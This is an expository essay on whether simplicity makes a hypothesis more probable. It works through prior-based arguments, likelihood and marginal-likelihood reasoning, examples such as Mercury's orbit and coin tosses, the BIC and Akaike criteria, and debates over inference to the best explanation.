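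Take theories about what kinds of substance exist, and suppose that the world contains either one kind or two, with a probability of 1/2 each. If there are four possible kinds, there are four one-kind theories, with a probability of 1/8 each. There are six ways to choose two kinds out of four, so each two-kind theory has a probability of 1/12. The result depends on how many kinds are possible:

| Possible kinds | Each one-kind theory | Each two-kind theory |
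|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 5 | 1/10 | 1/20 |

Huemer did not think the argument helped physicalism. He counted three one-kind theories of mind: physicalism, idealism (everything is mental) and neutral monism (everything consists of something both mental and physical). He counted only one two-kind theory, the dualism of mind and matter. On that count, dualism would have the highest prior. But if a neutral substance is possible, it could also exist alongside either matter or mind, so there are three two-kind theories as well, and the argument favours neither side. Once we allow for substances that nobody now believes in, the two-kind theories outnumber the one-kind theories. We should allow for them, because priors come before the evidence that led people to reject those substances.

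The simpler theories benefit only because each group gets the same prior probability. If we gave each theory the same probability, all ten theories in the four-kind example would get 1/10, and simplicity would make no difference. Huemer asks only that the groups' probabilities not be wildly different, but that is not enough to favour the simpler theories. If the two-kind group has a probability of 0.6 and the one-kind group has 0.4, every theory again gets 1/10. If the two-kind group has more than 0.6, each two-kind theory is more probable than each one-kind theory. The argument gives no reason why the two-kind group's probability should be 0.5 rather than 0.65.

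Another natural assumption is that each kind of substance exists with some probability p, independently of the others. With four possible kinds, the prior of any one-kind theory divided by the prior of any two-kind theory is

p(1 − p)³ / p²(1 − p)² = (1 − p) / p.

As with the defects in the clock, the simpler theory is more probable if the kinds are rare and less probable if they are common.

The example also leaves out worlds with three or four kinds of substance. If we include them and give each of the four groups a probability of 1/4, each one-kind theory gets 1/16. But the only theory on which all four kinds exist gets its group's whole 1/4, so the most complicated theory is four times as probable as any of the simplest. Someone might avoid this by supposing that there are infinitely many possible kinds, so that no theory is the most complicated. But then there are infinitely many one-kind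 theories, and their group's probability cannot be divided equally among them unless each gets zero.

Even if we accept the equal weights, a simple world is no more probable than a complicated one, because a one-kind world and a two-kind world each have a probability of 1/2. The argument shows only that if the world is complicated, it is harder to guess in which way.

### An endless list of theories

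Huemer's bounded asymmetry argument does not need equal weights. For any phenomenon there is a simplest theory, possibly tied with others, but no most complicated one, because one can always add another complication. The probabilities of all these theories cannot add up to more than 1, so they must eventually get smaller as the theories get more complicated.

The mathematics is correct. Suppose that H1, H2, H3 and so on is an infinite list of theories, no two of which can both be true. At most nine can have a probability above 1/10, because ten such probabilities would add up to more than 1. At most 99 can have a probability above 1/100. For any positive number, however small, only finitely many theories have a probability above it, so from some point on the list every theory has a probability no greater than that number. This is what it means for the probabilities to tend to zero.

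The proof works for any infinite list of rival theories, whatever their order. Suppose we list them from simplest to most complicated, then swap the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. We could assign probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on along the new list. These add up to 1 and tend to zero, but the more complicated theory in each swapped pair is twice as probable as the simpler one.

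The argument does rule out the view that, among infinitely many theories, each is less probable than the next more complicated one, because the rising probabilities would add up to more than 1. The opposite view is consistent, and the Solomonoff prior, which gives shorter computer programs more weight, builds in a preference of this sort. Scientists, however, compare only a few theories at a time, and the probabilities of any finite set of theories can be in any order.

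Huemer thought that the argument did not apply to physicalism and dualism, because they are not naturally steps in an infinite series. One could reply that they are, since after theories with one and two kinds of substance come theories with three, four and so on. Even then, dualism could be more probable than physicalism, because the probabilities might start to fall only after, say, the tenth step.

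In *The Perils of Parsimony*, Roche (2018) considers the claim that, other things being equal, the more parsimonious theory is preferable in terms of probability. He argues that a fairly weak version of this claim is false, which goes further than criticising particular arguments for it.

### Simplicity as a stand-in for background facts

Sober argues that the preference for simplicity may have no general justification. In some problems the simpler hypothesis has a higher likelihood, in others it has a higher prior, and in others it reduces the risk of overfitting. Which of these applies usually depends on empirical assumptions about the problem.

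In one of his examples, two students, Al and Beth, are in a seminar room overlooking a lake, and each thinks there is a sailboat with a red sail on the water. The simpler hypothesis is that they were looking at the same object, not two different ones. But suppose there are 20 objects on the lake and each student picks one to look at, independently and at random. The probability that they pick the same one is 1/20, so before we know what they are thinking, the odds are 19 to 1 against the simpler hypothesis. Their matching thoughts support it, but for it to become the more probable hypothesis, the match would have to be more than 19 times as likely if they were looking at the same object as if they were looking at different ones. If a fire-breathing sea serpent were rising from the lake, the simpler hypothesis would have a much higher prior probability, because everyone would be looking at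 the serpent.

Norton defends a similar view in *The Material Theory of Induction*. He thinks that when an appeal to simplicity is a good guide to the truth, it is shorthand for background facts. If we find a line of bird prints on a beach, left, right, left, right, we conclude that one bird walked by, not that two one-legged birds hopped in step. Further on, the sand is criss-crossed with many tracks. A single busy bird could have made them all, and Newton's rule that we should admit no more causes than are sufficient to explain the appearances would wrongly favour that explanation. Most people would conclude that there were many birds. We infer one bird in the first case because one-legged birds are rare, and many in the second because flocks are common.

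Newton justified his rule by claiming that nature is simple. Norton replies that chemists need more than ninety elements, where the alchemists used three or four. Chemists can explain carbon's chemistry by assuming that there is one type of carbon, but there are several, which differ in mass but behave alike chemically. Norton argues that we cannot justify assuming a single type by saying that nature contains only one. He doesn't object that the rule sometimes leads to errors, since any inductive rule will.

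A record of past success may be more useful if it is limited to one field or kind of case. Lange (2022) argues in *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice* that scientists have often found a common explanation for the same phenomenon in very different systems. Physicists used to attribute the current induced in a conductor to an electric force if the magnet was moving and to a magnetic force if the conductor was moving. Einstein noticed that the current was the same in both cases and proposed a single explanation. Each such discovery is some evidence that the next similarity will also have a single explanation, provided that the cases are alike in relevant ways. The same reasoning can count against simplicity in sociology and anthropology, where most explanations involve many factors and a very simple hypothesis is therefore likely to be an oversimplification.

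Critics of these views ask where the background facts come from. Brenner argues that our beliefs about the evolution of birds rest partly on earlier appeals to simplicity, because biologists infer common ancestors from shared traits without seriously considering extraterrestrial intervention. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* discusses a related challenge from Thomas Kelly, who suggests looking for inductions that seem rational even though the reasoner has no background knowledge of local facts. Velasco also doubts Sober's claim that parsimony always reduces to something else.

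Norton's beach example shows convincingly that background knowledge can outweigh the number of causes a hypothesis posits, and a general preference for fewer causes cannot explain why we treat the two sets of tracks differently. It is less clear that anyone could have learned enough about birds, or anything else, without ever preferring a simpler hypothesis to a contrived one. If no one could have, the deflationary account is right about most scientific uses of simplicity, but inquiry still has to begin with something like Swinburne's principle.

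### Lovely explanations and likely ones

Someone might still hope that simplicity raises a hypothesis's probability by making it a better explanation. Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, points out that the "best" explanation could mean the likeliest, which is most probably correct, or the loveliest, which would give us the most understanding if it were correct. Opium's "dormative power" is a very likely explanation of why it puts people to sleep, but not a lovely one, since it tells us almost nothing.

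Lipton takes the "best" explanation to mean the loveliest rather than the likeliest, because advice to infer the likeliest explanation is nearly uninformative without a way to identify it. He claims that scientists use loveliness, which includes simplicity, precision and scope, as a guide to likeliness.

Lipton's main example is Ignaz Semmelweis's investigation of childbed fever in a nineteenth-century hospital. Nearly all the women who caught the fever were in one of the two maternity wards, a difference that an epidemic influence on the whole district could not explain. Medical students examined women only in that ward, and they came there straight from performing autopsies, so Semmelweis inferred that they were infecting the women. When he had them disinfect their hands, the infections stopped. His explanation was lovely as well as likely, but a critic could say that comparing the wards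 led him to the cause and that loveliness played no part. Lipton admits that the more closely loveliness matches other signs of a good hypothesis, the easier it is to argue that those signs guided the scientist instead. He replies that it would be a strange coincidence if scientists consistently judged the loveliest explanations likeliest without being guided by loveliness.

That is a claim about how scientists judge hypotheses, and their judgements could be wrong. Lipton asks why we should suppose that ours is "the loveliest of all possible worlds". His answer draws on David Hume's argument that nobody can show induction to be reliable without assuming that it is. If Hume is right, the success of any other method of induction would be just as mysterious. This is a reasonable answer to someone who doubts all induction, but it doesn't explain to someone who trusts ordinary predictions why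 an explanation that gives more understanding should be more probable.

Even if lovelier explanations are more probable than their rivals, the loveliest one we have may still be false. Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" objection is that we can choose only from the explanations people have thought of, and the true one may not be among them. Suppose the three available hypotheses have probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The best is twice as probable as its nearest rival, but four times as likely to be false as true. New York, the pigeons and the nuclear test were a bad lot, because none of them was the source of Penzias and Wilson's signal.

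The usual reply, which Cabrera credits to Stathis Psillos and Lipton, is that scientists' background knowledge excludes most of the bad hypotheses before they start comparing explanations. Lipton adds that the best explanation must also be good enough, so scientists can decline to infer any of the available ones. But background knowledge can also exclude the right hypothesis. When Einstein proposed in 1905 that light consists of particles, physicists had strong reasons to think it was a wave, and most rejected his proposal for about twenty years. Cabrera answers that inductive reasoning is fallible, and that if our background beliefs were hopelessly wrong, every other method of induction would fail too.

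This is a good answer to a general sceptic, but it does not show when the best available explanation is good enough. In a later chapter of his book, *Inference to the Best Explanation*, Norton distinguishes preferring a hypothesis to its rivals from committing to it. The preference is often easy to justify, for instance when the evidence contradicts the rivals. Commitment requires a reason to think that no undiscovered hypothesis is better, and scientists often leave that assumption unstated because it is hard to defend.

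The bad lot is therefore a problem for the textbook rule that we should infer that the best explanation is true, but not for comparisons between two hypotheses. We can use Bayes' rule to calculate the odds between doubling and Harman's polynomial without knowing how probable it is that both are wrong.

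## When does the evidence itself favour the simpler hypothesis?

Simplicity can also make a hypothesis more probable by raising its likelihood. Suppose someone rolls a hidden die, which you know has 6, 12 or 60 sides, and tells you truthfully that it landed on 5. The probability of a 5 is 1/6 with six sides, 1/12 with twelve and 1/60 with sixty, so the result favours the six-sided die over the sixty-sided one by 10 to 1. The example comes from Bayesian Spectacles' *Ockham's Razor with Polyhedral Dice*, a blog post that traces the underlying idea to Jeffreys's work in the 1930s.

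All three dice can land on 5, but the probabilities of a die's outcomes have to add up to 1, so the more outcomes it has, the smaller their average probability. Huemer calls this the likelihood account and thinks it is the most promising of the four defences of parsimony he reviewed. He applies it to models, which are hypotheses that leave one or more free parameters open. Given any three measurements of Y at different values of X, some parabola will pass through or extremely close to all of them. A straight line will do so only if the third point happens to be in the right place. If the three points line up, that favours the straight-line model, because it could easily have failed to fit them.

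Positing more things often has the same effect as adding free parameters. When Leverrier proposed a new planet to explain the motion of Uranus, he could adjust its mass and its orbit, which Huemer counts as two parameters. With 83 new planets, he would have had 166 parameters and could have fitted almost any motion.

Huemer notes that this argument gives the simpler theory no advantage before the evidence comes in, and that it applies only if the simpler theory allows a narrower range of evidence. Even then, the simpler theory has a higher likelihood only on average over the outcomes it allows. For example, a roll of 5 would favour a sixty-sided die loaded to land on 5 half the time over a fair six-sided one.

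He doubts that physicalism passes this test. A physicalist can identify mental states with whatever brain states we find them correlated with, so physicalism is adjustable too. One could reply that physicalism leads us to expect some correlations, while dualism allows there to be none. That is fair, but how much it helps physicalism depends on how probable the correlations would be if dualism were true.

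### Averaging over a free parameter

To compare models, we need to know how probable the evidence is under each model as a whole, and not just under its best-fitting parameter value. The marginal likelihood gives this by averaging the likelihood over all values of the parameter, weighted by their prior probabilities. For a model M with a parameter θ,

P(E given M) = ∫ P(E given θ, M) × p(θ given M) dθ.

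Suppose you toss a coin ten times and write down the sequence of heads and tails. If the coin is fair, every sequence has a probability of (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024. The rival model says that the coin lands heads with some unknown probability θ, and gives every value of θ from 0 to 1 the same prior density. The marginal likelihood of a particular sequence with h heads is then

∫ θʰ(1 − θ)¹⁰⁻ʰ dθ = h!(10 − h)! / 11!

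with the integral running from 0 to 1.

| Heads in ten tosses | Probability of the sequence, unknown bias | Which model the sequence favours |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/2,772 | Fair coin, 2.7 to 1 |
| 7 | 1/1,320 | Fair coin, 1.3 to 1 |
| 8 | 1/495 | Unknown bias, 2.1 to 1 |
| 9 | 1/110 | Unknown bias, 9.3 to 1 |
| 10 | 1/11 | Unknown bias, 93 to 1 |

If we compared only the best fits, the fair coin could never win, because the other model can always set θ to 0.5. With five heads, the best fits are equally good, but the fair coin wins once we average over θ, because the other values of θ make an even split less probable. With nine heads, the best value of θ is 0.9, which makes the sequence about 40 times as probable as a fair coin does. Averaging reduces this factor to about 9, which still clearly favours the more flexible model.

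We should average over the values of θ, even though setting θ to exactly 0.9 after seeing nine heads would give the full factor of 40. Huemer's answer to this kind of objection is that making a theory more specific raises its likelihood but lowers its prior. Before the tosses, there was no more reason to pick 0.9 than 0.2 or 0.7, so the specific hypothesis deserves only a small part of the model's prior probability.

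The same answer applies to Harman's two formulas. Both fit the four measurements perfectly, so they have the same likelihood. The likelihood argument counts against the polynomial only if we treat it as one member of a large family of curves, most of which would have missed the measurements. Someone could still consistently give that one polynomial a high prior. The argument therefore reduces how much we have to assume about priors, but doesn't remove the need for such assumptions.

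### Mercury's orbit

After his success with Neptune, Leverrier tried to explain an anomaly in Mercury's motion in the same way. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the sun moves about 43 arc-seconds further each century than Newton's theory implied (an arc-second is 1/3,600 of a degree). Astronomers looked for an unseen planet, which they named Vulcan, but never confirmed a sighting. Others suggested rings of matter around the sun, a slightly flattened sun, or a small change to Newton's inverse-square law. Each proposal included a quantity that its supporters could adjust to match the observations. Einstein's general theory of relativity, announced in 1915, had no such quantity and implied an extra advance of 42.9 arc-seconds per century.

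Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, calculated how strongly the evidence available in the early 1920s favoured Einstein. They used a figure of 41.6 arc-seconds (standard deviation 2.0) from a 1921 paper by Charles Lane Poor, an astronomer who opposed relativity. If Einstein was right, measurements should follow a bell curve centred on 42.9 with that standard deviation. The curve's height at 41.6, called the probability density, is 0.16.

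For the adjustable Newtonian theory, they chose a bell curve centred on zero as the prior for the size of the extra advance, because Newton's theory had worked well and small departures from it were more believable than large ones. They gave it a standard deviation of 50 arc-seconds, because an effect as large as 100 would also have noticeably disturbed Venus, the earth and Mars. The density at 41.6 is then 0.0056. Dividing the density under Einstein's theory by this one, using unrounded values, gives a ratio of 28.6 to 1 in Einstein's favour, called the Bayes factor.

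The figure of 50 looks arbitrary, so Jefferys and Berger considered all other standard deviations. The Bayes factor never fell below 27.76. When they allowed any prior that is symmetric about zero and decreases away from it, the factor was still at least about 15.

That is a good answer to the charge that they chose the prior to suit Einstein, but the result depends on the prior being symmetric about zero. If the rival theory could only make the advance larger, all its prior probability would be on one side of zero, and the original factor of 28.6 would fall to about 14. The data would favour a rival that predicted exactly 41.6 over Einstein's theory by about 1.2 to 1, but nobody had a reason to predict that number before measuring it.

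General relativity is simpler than its rival here only in that it has no free parameter to fit to Mercury's orbit. Its equations are much harder than Newton's, so someone who measured simplicity by elegance might have ranked the theories the other way round.

### The Bayesian information criterion

The integral is easy for a coin, but for most models nobody can calculate it exactly. With plenty of data, however, the likelihood usually has one narrow peak around the best-fitting parameter value. We can then approximate the integral by multiplying the height of the peak by its width, just as we would find the area of a rectangle. If the prior is spread evenly over some range, this gives

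marginal likelihood ≈ best-fit likelihood × (width of peak / width of prior).

Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, call the fraction in brackets the Occam factor. It is small when the data rule out most of the parameter values the model allowed beforehand. For the coin with five heads, the best-fit likelihood is 1/1,024, the peak is effectively about 0.4 wide and the prior is 1 wide, so the approximation gives about 1/2,600, close to the exact 1/2,772.

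Estimates usually become more precise in proportion to the square root of the number of observations, n, so the width of the peak shrinks as 1/√n. A model with k free parameters has k such widths, and multiplying them gives something proportional to n^(−k/2). Taking logarithms and dropping everything that does not grow with n leaves the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978:

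log (marginal likelihood) ≈ log L − (k/2) log n.

Here L is the best-fit likelihood. For ten tosses, the one free parameter costs the unknown-bias model a factor of √10, or about 3.2. BIC therefore favours the fair coin by 3.2 to 1 after five heads, where the exact figure is 2.7, and the unknown bias by 12.5 to 1 after nine heads, where it is 9.3. (Akaike's criterion, which aims at accurate prediction, subtracts k instead of (k/2) log n.)

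BIC leaves out the prior only because the prior's width does not grow with n. This makes BIC look like a measure of simplicity that needs no prior, but the omission can matter with ten tosses, or even a few hundred.

### Common causes

Before electronic computers, publishers of mathematical tables had to guard against plagiarism. Jefferys and Berger describe a table of 1,000 sines, which the compiler calculates to five decimal places and then rounds to four. About 100 of the five-place values end in a 5, and the compiler can round each of these up or down at random without making the table noticeably less accurate. Suppose a competitor then publishes a table with the same pattern of rounding. The match was certain if the competitor copied the table, but its probability was only 1/2¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰, if the competitor calculated the table independently. Even someone who initially thought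 copying very improbable would have to change their mind.

This is the likelihood argument applied to causes. A single cause would make the two tables agree, whereas with separate causes the agreement would be a coincidence. The argument works only if separate causes would probably have produced different results. Jefferys and Berger use an invented exam as an illustration. Two students give identical answers to all 30 questions, but every answer is correct, so the match is no sign of cheating. Two others also give identical answers, but 11 of them are wrong, which is much more suspicious.

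Biologists reason about common ancestors in the same way. Two species might have similar versions of a working gene because most changes would stop it working. That can't explain similar pseudogenes, which are stretches of DNA that resemble genes but no longer do anything. Humans and chimpanzees have nearly identical pseudogenes, which is strong evidence that they inherited them from a common ancestor.

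Here too, Sober thinks the justification usually depends on empirical assumptions. He also warns that common-cause models are not always simpler than separate-cause ones, so evidence for a common cause isn't always evidence for the simpler model.

We may also learn little about a common cause from evidence that it exists. At around 18 months, children start sorting objects into categories without being asked, and they start wanting names for everything. They also begin to solve puzzles about hidden objects at around the time they start using the word "gone". Each pair of changes suggests a common cause. Sober reports that changes are correlated within each pair and not between the pairs. This favours a separate cause for each pair over a general improvement in memory or attention that explains all four changes. The separate causes could be new ways of representing categories and hidden objects.

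Even a correct inference of this kind may leave the conclusion improbable. Humans and chimpanzees both comfort their young, and humans do so because they feel empathy. Sober accepts that this raises the probability that our common ancestor felt empathy, but not that it makes empathy highly probable in either the ancestor or chimpanzees.

### Why the prior matters more than the number of parameters

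Unlike the marginal likelihood, BIC penalises every free parameter equally. Suppose the coin comes from a mint whose coins are always nearly fair, so that θ must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. This model has one free parameter, just like the model that allows every value from 0 to 1.

| Model | Free parameters | Sequence with five heads | Sequence with nine heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0 | 1/1,024 | 1/1,024 |
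| θ between 0.4 and 0.6 | 1 | 1/1,093 | 1/746 |
| θ between 0 and 1 | 1 | 1/2,772 | 1/110 |

After five heads, the fair coin beats the mint's model by only 1.07 to 1, compared with 2.7 to 1 against the wider model. A free parameter barely lowers the marginal likelihood when every value it can take fits the data nearly as well as the best one. After nine heads the mint's model gains little, because even its best value, 0.6, fits badly. The marginal likelihood falls when a model puts prior probability on parameter values that fit badly, and the number of parameters is only a rough guide to how much it does so.

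We can therefore make a flexible model look as bad as we like by making its prior vaguer. If Jefferys and Berger had given the adjustable Newtonian theory a standard deviation of 5,000 arc-seconds instead of 50, the Bayes factor in favour of Einstein would have been about 2,000 with the same measurement. *A note on the area under the likelihood and the fake evidence* (2026) warns that vague priors can change the marginal likelihood radically. Priors spread evenly over an infinite range, which statisticians often use for estimating parameters, can't be used here because they contain an arbitrary constant that carries over into the result. Jefferys and Berger's approach of giving the rival the most favourable prior from a reasonable class protects well against overly vague priors, but it isn't always practical for models with many parameters.

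The statistician Andrew Gelman has a different complaint. In *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), he writes that he almost always wishes he were fitting a bigger model than the one he is using. He accepts the physicist David MacKay's example of preferring a smooth function to a wiggly one, but dislikes using the same idea to choose between a few separate models. On his view, a bigger model needs a more carefully chosen prior, but that is no reason to go back to a smaller one. In the example of the mint's coin, a well-chosen prior removed almost all of the penalty, which supports his view.

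The likelihood argument also gives no reason to prefer the simpler hypothesis when the rivals predict the same evidence, as special relativity and Lorentz's ether theory do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Simplicity* discusses an example from particle physics. In a type of radioactive decay, half a unit of spin seems to go missing. Physicists say a neutrino carries it away, but two neutrinos with a quarter of a unit each would explain it equally well. Neither would be idle, because the explanation needs both. Each hypothesis gives the missing half-unit a probability of 1, so this evidence cannot favour one neutrino over two.

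### Which model will predict best?

Lotfi and colleagues argue that the common practice of using the marginal likelihood to choose a model for making predictions confuses two questions. The marginal likelihood is the probability of the data under the model and its prior. Someone who wants predictions needs to know how well the model will predict new data after it has learned from the old.

The difference is easiest to see if we write the marginal likelihood as a product of predictions, one for each observation given the earlier ones. For nine heads followed by a tail, the unknown-bias model gives the first head a probability of 1/2, the second 2/3, the third 3/4 and so on up to 9/10 for the ninth, then 1/11 for the tail. The product is 1/110, as before. The early predictions count as much as the late ones, even though they are based on little or no data.

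Lotfi and colleagues generated 100 noisy data points from a sum of waves with nine frequencies and compared a model that included all nine with one that included only three. The larger model fitted the true curve much better, but the logarithm of the marginal likelihood was 53.8 for the smaller model and 28.9 for the larger one, a Bayes factor of more than ten billion in favour of the wrong model. The larger model predicted new points better once it was fitted to about 50, but the smaller one had the higher marginal likelihood until there were 297 data points.

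The problem was largely the larger model's prior. It made large high-frequency waves at least as probable as large low-frequency ones, whereas in the process that generated the data the higher frequencies tended to be weaker. With a prior that reflected this, the model did well on both small and large datasets, even though it kept all its parameters. The experiment is consistent with Bayes' rule, but it shows that trusting a ranking based on a prior chosen for convenience can be a serious mistake.

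They found a similar problem with 25 neural networks for classifying images. With a narrow prior on the networks' parameters, networks with a higher marginal likelihood tended to be more accurate on new images. As they widened the prior, this correlation became negative, even though the width had little effect on accuracy. The approximation they tested may explain some of this, because it assumes a distribution with a single peak, while the true distribution for a neural network has many.

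Their partial remedy, the conditional marginal likelihood, ignores the early predictions by letting each model learn from some of the data and scoring it only on the rest. In the wave example, this strongly favoured the larger model. For the neural networks, higher scores went with higher accuracy whatever the prior, except that some of the largest networks, which were overconfident, scored too low for their accuracy.

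Later work has not settled on a replacement. *A Critical Exploration of "Bayesian Model Selection, Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization"*, a blog post presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, challenges some of the original paper's assumptions and examines whether the conditional version suits deep learning. *Automated Model Discovery via Multi-modal & Multi-step Pipeline* (2025) keeps BIC but adds a score from an AI system that looks at plots of the fitted models and judges how well they would extend beyond the data. *Scalable Simulation-Based Model Inference with Test-Time Complexity Control* (2026) notes more generally that the prior implicitly defines which kind of complexity is penalised, and that this may not be the kind that matters for the task.

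*Robust model selection using likelihood as data* (2026) raises a problem that resembles van Fraassen's bad lot. A model can have a high posterior probability just because the alternatives are worse, so the probability does not measure how close the model is to the truth. The paper proposes a method that estimates how well each model fits and how uncertain that estimate is, instead of only dividing probability among the candidates.

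### Should the best explanation get a bonus?

Bayes' rule never mentions explanation. The philosopher Igor Douven has studied a modified rule, called EXPL, that does. You first apply Bayes' rule, then add a bonus to the hypothesis that best explains the evidence, and finally rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If Bayes' rule gives the best explanation a probability of p and the bonus is b, its new probability is

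(p + b) / (1 + b).

With p = 0.6 and b = 1/3, for example, the probability rises to 0.7.

Van Fraassen objected in 1989 that anyone who follows such a rule can be led into bets that are certain to lose money. Suppose that some evidence E has a probability of 1/2. If E turns up, Bayes' rule would give hypothesis H a probability of 0.6, but you will add a bonus and make it 0.7. A bookmaker who knows this can offer you three bets, each of which you will consider fair at the time:

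- Before you know whether E is true, you sell a ticket for 60p that pays £1 if H is true. The sale is cancelled if E turns out to be false.
- You bet 5p at even odds that E is true.
- If E is true, you buy the ticket back for 70p.

If E is true, you lose 10p on the ticket and win 5p on the bet. If E is false, you lose 5p on the bet. You are 5p worse off either way, and you can know this without finding out whether H is true.

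The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two replies. Patrick Maher and Brian Skyrms pointed out that a gain in one respect, such as reaching the truth sooner, may outweigh a loss in another. Douven argued in 1999 that we should judge a rule for changing beliefs together with the decision rules that accompany it, and described a consistent package that includes a form of abduction. For instance, someone who knows that they will soon pay 70p for the ticket could refuse to sell it for 60p. These replies show that a bonus need not be irrational, but they do not show that it is beneficial.

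Douven used computer simulations to try to show that it does. A simulated agent receives a coin chosen at random from eleven, whose probabilities of landing heads are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. It watches a series of tosses and names the coin once a hypothesis reaches a probability of 90%. Agents using EXPL usually identified the coin sooner than agents using Bayes' rule, but they also made more mistakes. Douven argues that speed is sometimes worth the loss of accuracy, as it could be for a doctor whose patient urgently needs treatment. Others have since reported similar results, including in a 2025 study of economic models.

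A review of Douven's book *The Art of Abduction* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that none of the eleven hypotheses is simpler or broader in scope than the others. They differ only in how well they fit the tosses, which Bayes' rule already takes into account. The review also suggests that an agent could get the same results by using Bayes' rule with a threshold below 90%. This is correct for a single update. With a bonus of 1/3, EXPL reaches 90% when Bayes' rule reaches about 87%. If the agent adds a bonus after every toss, the two methods are no longer equivalent, because earlier bonuses carry over and the final probabilities can depend on the order of the heads and tails. The first objection still holds, because the bonus in the simulations rewards fit with the evidence, so the results are not evidence that simplicity deserves a bonus.

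Lipton suggested using explanatory considerations to choose the priors and any unclear likelihoods, then applying Bayes' rule as usual. This avoids the sure losses and makes it easier to avoid counting simplicity twice. After five heads in ten tosses, the marginal likelihoods already favour the fair-coin hypothesis by 2.7 to 1 because it has no adjustable bias, so a further bonus for that would reward it twice.

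## Does preferring simplicity help even if the world is not simple?

Arguments from priors and likelihoods are meant to show that simpler hypotheses are more probable. Other defences of simplicity don't depend on that claim. They concern how well a hypothesis will predict, how far we can trust its fit to the data we have, and how often we will have to change our minds before we reach the truth. If these defences work, even someone who thinks the world is complicated has a reason to prefer simple hypotheses.

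### Overfitting

In Sober's sealed-pot experiment, a bumpy curve through every point reproduces the instruments' errors along with the real relationship. If we repeat the experiment, the errors will be different and the bumps in the curve will be in the wrong places. This is called overfitting, and it is why complex models, as Sober notes, often predict new data badly even though they fit the old data perfectly.

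A small example shows how this can favour a false model. Suppose you measure a quantity 100 times, and each measurement has a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The true value, unknown to you, is 0.05. One model has no free parameters and fixes the value at zero, which is false. Another allows any value, including the true one, and you estimate it by averaging your measurements.

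You can now use both models to predict another 100 measurements. If a model's value is wrong by d, the log-likelihood of the new measurements is on average 100 × d²/2 lower than with the true value. For the first model d is always 0.05, so the log-likelihood is 0.125 lower on average. For the second, d is the error in your average, which is typically about 0.1, so the log-likelihood is 0.5 lower on average, and the first model predicts better even though it is false.

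Leaving the value open improves the predictions only if the true value is further from zero than the typical error in estimating it, which is 1/√n for n measurements. With 10,000 measurements the typical error falls to 0.01, so the second model predicts better. How simple a model should be therefore depends on how much data we have, as well as on what the world is like.

This defence of simplicity also avoids Popper's objection to Jeffreys, because the parabola model can be at least as probable as the straight-line model and still predict worse.

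### Akaike's criterion

To compare the two models above, we had to know the true value. In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed how to estimate a model's predictive accuracy from the data already collected. Predictive accuracy here means the log-likelihood that the fitted model gives, on average, to a new data set of the same size from the same source.

A model's fit to the old data overstates this, because we used those data to set its parameters. In the example, the average of the measurements fits the old data better than the true value does, by 0.5 on average, and fits new data worse by the same amount. The total overstatement is 1. Each further free parameter adds about another 1, so for a model with k free parameters

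estimated accuracy = log L − k,

where L is the best-fit likelihood, as in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC).

Philosophers had usually treated simplicity as an obscure metaphysical notion. Norton's chapter *Simplicity in Model Selection* describes it as quite a revelation when Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober pointed out in 1994 that statisticians had built simplicity into explicit rules. The penalty for complexity in Akaike's rule corrects an error that we know we make whenever we judge a model by the data we fitted it to. The rule is attractive because this correction does not assume that the world is simple.

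BIC subtracts (k/2) log n instead of k, so the two criteria can disagree. Suppose you have 100 observations and two models:

| | Three parameters | Four parameters |
|---|---|---|
| log L | −120 | −118.5 |
| Akaike's criterion | −123 | −122.5 |
| BIC | −126.9 | −127.7 |

The fourth parameter raises the log-likelihood by 1.5, so the larger model's best fit makes the data about 4.5 times as probable. Akaike's criterion subtracts 1 for the extra parameter and favours the larger model by 0.5. BIC subtracts half the logarithm of 100, about 2.3, and favours the smaller model by 0.8. BIC has the larger penalty whenever there are at least eight observations. If the same gain had come from only 15 observations, BIC's penalty would have been about 1.4 and it would have favoured the larger model too.

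According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Forster and Sober see no real conflict here because the criteria serve different purposes. BIC approximates the marginal likelihood, so given equal priors, a difference of 0.8 makes the smaller model about 2.2 times as probable as the larger one. Akaike's criterion estimates which model will predict better once fitted. One could consistently think the smaller model is more probably true and still use the larger one for forecasting.

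The difference matters most when a simple model is exactly right. Suppose the true value in the measurement example is zero. Akaike's criterion will still favour the model that leaves the value open about 16% of the time, however many measurements you make. BIC will do so about 3% of the time with 100 measurements, and less often with more. That is a good reason to use BIC if you want to know whether the value is zero. If you only want predictions, the mistake does little harm, because with many measurements your estimate will be very close to zero.

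Others think the conflict is real. Many statisticians hope to resolve it by finding which criterion performs best in the widest range of situations. The philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn thought the weight a scientist gives to simplicity is a matter of taste. Sober objects that Kuhn gave little argument for this, and that we can't settle the question without examining particular proposals. Sober seems to be right at least in the example with four parameters, where someone has to choose between the two aims, but mathematics then determines the size of the penalty.

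Special relativity and Lorentz's ether theory make the same predictions, so predictive accuracy gives no reason to prefer special relativity. Sober accepts that a justification for using simplicity to choose between theories that make different predictions does not carry over to cases like this.

### Curves chosen after seeing the data

Forster and Sober also raised a difficulty for Akaike's approach, which philosophers call the subfamily problem. Suppose we treat the best-fitting curve from the four-parameter model as a separate model. It contains only one curve, so it has no free parameters, and its score is −118.5 instead of −122.5. A bumpy curve through every observation would score higher still. If this move were legitimate, the penalty could always be avoided, and the criterion would always favour the curve with the best fit.

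Sterkenburg answers in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* that results like Akaike's concern what is probable before we collect the data, given models we have already specified. A correct list of ten coin-toss results is remarkable only if you wrote it before the tosses. Similarly, a bumpy curve that fits these particular observations would have missed most of the observations we might have made instead.

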